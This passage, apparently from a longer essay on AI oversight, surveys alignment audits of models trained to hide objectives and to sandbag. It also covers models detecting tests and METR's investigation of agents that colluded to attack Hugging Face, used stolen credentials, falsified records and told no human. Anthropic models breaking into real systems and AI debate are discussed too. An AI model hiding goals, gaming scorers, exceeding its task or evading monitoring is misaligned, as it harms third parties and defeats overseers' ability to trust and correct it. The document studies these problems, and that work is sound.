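The researchers then used these results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

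Training was more promising. Models trained on thousands of these experiments became better at predicting how edits would change their own answers, including in kinds of test they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

Such experiments can confirm only causes someone thinks to test. The investigating model found the effect of the parameter names because it tried changing them. If a more capable system acted on a consideration its overseers had never thought of, they would not know which part of the prompt to edit.

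## Finding a model's hidden objective when the answer is known

When investigators find no hidden cause for a model's behaviour, they usually can't tell whether they missed one or there was none. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model to pursue a particular objective, then asking other people to identify that objective without being told what it is.

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check an auditor's answer without relying on the model's own account. Research on human motives has no equivalent. Psychologists usually have to ask people why they did something, and people can be sincerely wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were.

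Researchers still need to check that training gave the model the objective they intended. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an objective can't be determined from behaviour without further assumptions. But the researchers know what they taught the model, and they can test whether it acts on that objective in situations they left out of the training.

### Anthropic's auditing game

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has an undesired objective. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit.

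Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such errors, including high scores for any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and new ones that it learned about only during testing. It had learned that reward models favour all these behaviours, which had nothing else in common. The researchers concluded that its objective was to get high scores from reward models.

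At first the model readily admitted this. The researchers therefore trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After letting the teams explore freely for a time, the researchers told them about one of the 52 habits and asked them to find its cause and everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors. The fourth team, which failed, was the only one without access to the training data.

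When questioned, the model gave hints but did not disclose its objective. Asked why it had put chocolate in sushi, it answered vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Auditors also started a private note for the model about what it should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes completed the note by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

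The training data was decisive because a very small part of it described the errors. Teams that found those documents could read the list of errors there or ask the model about errors in reward models.

One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into "features", which researchers try to interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and searched the features it activated until they found one connected to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, although the team's method had seemed to extract hidden information from the model.

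The tool did help when auditors started from one odd habit. Searching the data with the chocolate omelette recipe turned up only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote that recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. The winning teams also had training data that included a small set of documents explaining what was wrong with the model, an advantage that real auditors may lack.

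Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They questioned it indirectly, by having it write the user's next message and by having it complete a description of the assistant's strange behaviour. In the original game, these methods had revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after the model had learned to conceal its objective. A feature inside the model still became active when the model exploited many of the different errors. In the original Llama model, this feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers did not run an audit with human teams, so they don't know whether anyone would have recognised what the feature meant.

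### AuditBench

Testing auditing methods on one model can't show which of them work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

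The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on documents confessed on about half of the prompts that tested for confession, while those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The researchers also used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing. The weaker kind used examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger kind also marked confessions as bad answers.

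The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with up to ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a text outside a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
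| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses inflates these rates. An agent that always included flattery in its list would be right about the four flattering models without asking them anything. Like Cronbach's judges, it would rely on an accurate stereotype.

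Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. With these harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent less successful.

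Some tools could produce good evidence by themselves but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue a text, it never did. The helper model helped by generating up to 100 varied prompts at a time, which the agent did not do itself. Other tools distracted the agent. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those.

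The agent could also see the right evidence without working out what it meant. One model responded to impossible programming problems with code that only gave the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The right hypothesis is easy to check once someone has suggested it, but the agent had to think of it first. The researchers expect that more capable agents may use the tools better.

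### When there may be nothing to find

The teams in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong with the model. An auditor of a real model doesn't know this, and has to detect any problem without accusing a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities. Sandbagging here means deliberately doing badly on tests to hide a capability. One team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

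In the first phase, the auditors used transcripts, varied prompts and tools that read internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

Training the models worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability, but harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An overseer who wants to know whether a model was deceiving her needs to tell these cases apart, though a developer who only wants to know how capable the model is may not.

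### What overseers can do with a model and not with a person

These audits used kinds of access that nobody has to another person. An auditor can rerun a conversation with one detail changed, and unlike a person, the model won't remember the earlier attempt. The agent compared how one model treated users from different AI companies, and found that it praised Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor may also be able to read what the model was trained on.

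Auditors can also intervene inside a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, in each of two models. They report that they found features associated with each objective, and that suppressing these features completely stopped the planted behaviour. But they already knew which prompts triggered the behaviour, so this was easier than a blind audit.

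Another method is to retrain a copy of the model and see how quickly it learns to misbehave. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers when told this. Ten standard ways of provoking hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on open examples of the misbehaviour, changing only a small fraction of their parameters. The models with the hidden behaviour learned to show it openly faster than the harmless ones did.

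The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, usually in response to unusual prompts. When the researchers let training change 5% of the available parameters, the model learned to make such claims openly at 64% of the rate that unrestricted training produced. Under the same limit, it did not learn to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in it. The auditor doesn't have to know what triggers a behaviour, but must suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

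The audits show that overseers can sometimes discover a motive without relying on similarity or on being told, as premise 2 says people do. Three of Anthropic's four teams discovered an objective that the model refused to admit, and they did not have to assume that it thought as they would. The premise is therefore too pessimistic about developers, who have the training data and can examine the model as they like. It fits better for customers and outside inspectors who can only talk to a model, because they depend on its answers much as people depend on each other's. The team that failed was closer to their position, since it did not have the training data.

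Even the developers' advantage is unreliable. AuditBench's agent did better with clever prompting than with tools that read internal activity, and neither helped much with the hardest models. These experiments also used models far less capable than the systems premise 3 describes, so they don't show whether the same access would be enough to audit a system that understood the auditors' tools and could plan around them.

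### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the kind of narrow training used to plant them changes a small part of a model's internal workings, in ways researchers can interpret. An objective that developed gradually over long training might not leave such a clear trace.

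Planting an objective can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that an earlier project had taught a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. That training also taught them to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason, so an auditor learned nothing from asking. The researchers retrained 80 models on the same rules with a method that preserved more of their general abilities. One tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that regained the most ability.

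A low success rate in an audit may therefore mean that the objective was well hidden, or that planting it damaged the model. Nobody yet knows which way of planting objectives best imitates the real case. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in AuditBench shows how much this choice can affect the result.

### Models that recognise tests

Auditors also assume that a model behaves the same during an audit as it would elsewhere, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that this ability grows with each generation. Stronger models more easily spot inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction, so they may recognize a test that earlier models did not.

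Researchers usually measure whether a model recognizes a test by counting how often it writes in its reasoning that it may be in one. In a November 2026 OpenAI study of six models, every model did so in more than half of the test cases. They also did so in a minority of real-use cases, so their suspicions were sometimes wrong. Rates differ greatly between tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its environments hardly ever mentioned being tested, though they may have noticed without writing it down.

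Anthropic accepts that its Mythos 5 model does not always say so when it recognises a test. Newer models can even recognise tests more often while mentioning them less. The UK AI Security Institute found a clear sign of this when it compared two versions of Claude Opus. The newer version was several times as likely to identify a test when researchers asked it afterwards, but it mentioned being tested much less often without prompting.

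Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, looked for a way to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a known answer for each prompt, just as planting an objective gives researchers a known motive. They then tried three families of tools that read the model's internal activity, without adapting them to the symbol's meaning. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues.

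Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. However, Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests a larger effect. peralice gave Anthropic's Fable models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, an auditor who announced a test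 would seriously underestimate how often the newer model cheats.

The OpenAI study suggests that a model can fail a test by misjudging the tester's motive, as well as pass one by guessing it. The study compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the test. The difference seems to have depended on what a model took the test to be for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because some mistook the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

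OpenAI also studies behaviour in real use and has AI agents search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, or made up records without telling the user. Nobody planted this behaviour, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. In an earlier case, an agent inside OpenAI switched off security alerts. OpenAI says a user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include alerts from the monitoring system. An agent trying to escape monitoring might have done the same.

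## Reconstructing the motives of AI agents after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Nobody had planted an objective in these agents, so investigators had no known motive to check their explanations against.

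In late August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concluded that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than about stealing the test's solutions. The Decoder's earlier article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had given stealing the solutions as their goal and had summarised OpenAI's own account the same way.

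### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

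METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so three people could read only selected passages. They used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the rest, with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

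On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. For 93 messages, they found the exact action that sent the message, and for another six they probably found the right agent. They didn't learn until this visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

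OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. A private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR says the report notes every other removal that was important to its conclusions. One noted removal is background on how OpenAI trained and used the attack's main model.

### Why the scorer mattered more than the answers

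In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that the flaw can't be used this way in 30–40% of the programs, though they had not intended to set impossible tasks. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

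More answers would therefore have been little use to the agents. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began on 11 July, most of the activity on the message board was aimed at making a cheat look legitimate. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. What the agents already had and how they spent their time are better evidence for the revised motive than anything they said about themselves.

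The incident also shows why a desire is not enough to explain an act. Someone who knew that the agents wanted a high score and had the answers would have expected them to submit the answers. They attacked another company instead because they had a false belief about their overseers, just as the host had a false belief about the train strike. According to premise 3, we should expect a far more capable system to understand its overseers well.

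The investigators also had an analysis agent classify the stated reasons of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
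| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Taking an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer, but most also mentioned solutions or records, so these counts do little to show which of the two explanations is right. When the analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR considers even this division ambiguous, since an agent might want another agent's records for reasons other than copying its solution. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they did not estimate the probability that their conclusion was correct. The original explanation was probably right about some of the agents.

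Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One that became a leading coordinator reasoned that it might find other agents' logs for its task, and that the logs could contain new ideas even if those agents had all failed. It also reasoned that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they should have lost interest once Hugging Face turned out to have little information about it. Activity did fall sharply, and METR thinks the lack of useful results was partly responsible. But a large share of the agents also stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, so the fall is weak evidence of their motive.

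### Agents that helped, hesitated or refused

Several agents ended their own runs early so that the rest could learn what the scorer did next, which could only help the others. This is weaker evidence of altruism than it seems, because many of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they should not have had. One of them reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose by stopping.

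The agents may also have been following orders. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they could have taken requests on the message board as instructions. Jones and Harris's readers gave too little weight to the fact that someone else had chosen the debater's side, and an investigator who explains the agents' behavior by loyalty to their peers could be making the same mistake. METR did not investigate whether the agents were following orders, which was outside the agreed questions.

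Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and took no part in it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials, so it apparently objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into a company.

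No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One of these agents decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

### Falsified records and sympathetic analysts

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had created false entries, such as a result that the recorded command had not produced. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, and the investigators saw none that said they wanted to fool humans. But better forgeries would have been harder to find, and the scan missed some of the crude ones.

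The chains of thought were probably more trustworthy than the records of actions. METR looked for evidence that agents had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. But reasoning that isn't meant to deceive can still omit what influenced a decision, as the tests with planted hints showed.

Agents also rarely wrote about deceiving people, but some deceived people anyway. One proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a temporary diagnostic. A search for stated intentions to deceive would miss an agent that wrote a misleading description without discussing why.

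The analysis agents were a more serious weakness. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One analysis agent's account of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change's description was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

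METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, though no person could have covered so much material in six days. The errors may also favor the agents being studied, because an analyst that reasons much like its subject may accept a poor excuse for the same reason the subject did.

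### Causes the investigators could not test

The investigators could not rerun the main model with one detail changed, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, they could have told new copies that the scorer would check only the answer. If those copies had submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face, this would have been strong evidence that the false belief caused the attack.

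The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does discuss causes. It calls reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) a common problem in training, and warns that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. According to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour back to May and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

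### The proposal for root-cause investigations

Before publishing its findings, METR had proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Investigators would mainly try to determine what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives, The Decoder reports. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

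The proposal would give investigators much more access than METR got at OpenAI. They would be able to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether that part caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

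*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", gives another reason for such work. A harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, and researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern only in part, because the agents had no apparent grudge against the company but often knew that they were acting outside their task.

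Critics of the investigation said it had too few people and too narrow a remit. Some also argued it could not be independent while OpenAI could cut the text and decide whether to invite METR again. METR concedes that its wish not to discourage companies from calling in outsiders affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI did twice invite the investigators back when their data was incomplete. OpenAI's control over the text is a greater problem for questions about training, where METR reports that OpenAI removed relevant background, than for the finding about the scorer.

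### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has since promised METR wider access to investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that staff may share confidential information. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that its own review had missed, which led it to find the fourth incident. METR also published a report in November on AI's role in Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this is separate from the investigation.

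In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's computer during a hacking exercise. To find out what the model had believed, Anthropic read its reasoning and then questioned it. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had considered that the computer might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When questioned, the model described the computer as a purpose-built target in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the computer was real but still thought the exercise included it.

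The model's later answers agree with its reasoning at the time, but they could also be a plausible reconstruction, like the shoppers' explanations for choosing a pair of stockings. Even if the model sincerely believed the computer was part of the exercise, it may have believed this because it was convenient. Anthropic thinks its models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes a model that was "fundamentally confused" about what was happening. Before the attack, the model had made its real target unreachable and then tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test kept it running. That suggests it was not determined to succeed by any means, but it doesn't settle whether the model was honestly mistaken about the computer.

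## Overseeing outputs without anticipating strategies

METR and Anthropic were trying to work out, after the damage was done, why models had acted as they did. Overseers would have less need to know this if they could check a system's output before it takes effect. Wherever people can judge a result without knowing how or why the system arrived at it, oversight does not depend on anticipating the system's strategies, contrary to Premise 4.

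### When checking is easier than producing

A formal proof is the clearest case. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language so exact that every line must follow from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list, and a fairly simple program can check it. Checking takes no insight, even though finding the proof may take years or a system far more capable than any mathematician. Nobody has to guess what kind of argument the system will use, and its motive doesn't matter, because even a hostile system can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. If they need a program never to delete or alter a file, a proof that it never deletes one isn't enough.

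Advice whose effects appear years later is much harder to check. Suppose an education ministry asks an AI system how schools should teach reading, and the system recommends a new curriculum. The ministry won't know for a decade or more how well the children read as adults, and even then it won't know how they would have done under the old curriculum. In the meantime, it can only assess the argument for the change, and its officials might need to know most of what the system knows about reading to do that well.

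*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the difficulty of judging tasks that people can't perform themselves. In some of these tasks people can still recognise success, as when a robot does a backflip. In harder ones, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may a reply to that criticism.

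### How debate works

Their solution is to have two equally capable systems argue in front of a weaker judge:

1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer and against the other's.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the paper's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of the passport, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other's case.

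A second example shows how much a weak judge could achieve in principle. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one of them is wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it and gives a count for each part, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

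This works because if the total is false, at least one of its halves must also be false, and Bob can find it. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that in ordinary arguments, too, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

Debate between AIs may not reliably favor the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that misleading arguments could let a compelling lie win on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so complicated that even an equally capable opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong can't efficiently find the false step.

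If the assumption holds, debate answers premise 4 because an equally capable system looks for the flaws another system might have hidden, and the human judge only has to follow the argument.

### Experiments with human judges

Early tests of debate had mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and the judge could question them between turns. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from them. But another study that year found that when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat asking them the question directly.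 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from giving judges evidence they lacked rather than from better checking.

Two later experiments tested people who already held beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated the claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, which made them more likely to choose the wrong one of two statements.

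| Experiment | Judges right beforehand | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but judges were still wrong roughly 30% to 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could have been chance.

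In consultancy, where nobody argues against the consultant, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Of the judges who were wrong at first, 75% ended up right after the consultant argued for the right answer. But of the judges who were right at first, 51% ended up wrong after the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

Judges' confidence was somewhat useful as a guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues found that 61% of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Confidence ratings could help an organisation decide which cases need a second look, but the most confident judges were still overconfident, and only 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy after debate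 to 65%. Having the judges discuss the case did not add to accuracy.

In practice, an overseer usually sees the system's answer and knows the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studied this situation and found no overall benefit from two simple forms of help. In the first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half the participants had first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

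Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of oversight with simply accepting the system's answer. Someone who always accepted this model's answers would be right 75% of the time without catching any errors, just as a listener who believes everything never catches a liar. They also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't. On the factual questions, participants who questioned the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, though they may have asked more about the harder questions.

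### Models as judges

People don't have time to judge everything an AI system produces, so developers also use weaker models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped these judges less reliably than it helped people. When they gave the judges no particular starting beliefs, debate significantly improved only one of five commercial models, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite statistically significant. All three small open models got worse, and one fell from 72% to 48%.

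Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges did better with a critic than with only the proposer's defence. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

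Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could then work through the program with that input. In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. The hypothesis fits the example of the primes, where Bob helps by turning a claim the judge cannot assess into one she can.

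Showing a judge a model's reasoning can make the judge less accurate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B judged answers to factual questions. About 23% of the answers were right. It accepted 58% of them when it saw only the answers, and 88% when it also saw the reasoning, which reduced its accuracy from 58% to 33%. On a different set of questions, where 94% of the answers were right, accepting more answers raised its accuracy from 75% to 95%. A developer who tested the judge only on the second set would conclude that the reasoning had helped.

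Carro and colleagues also had panels of three model judges discuss each debate. When all three were copies of the same model, a judge who alone was right gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong adopted it only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The researchers think the same-model result may challenge the assumption that lies are harder to defend than the truth. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from judges who were under pressure from a majority and whose initial beliefs had been assigned to them.

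### When judges' approval becomes the training signal

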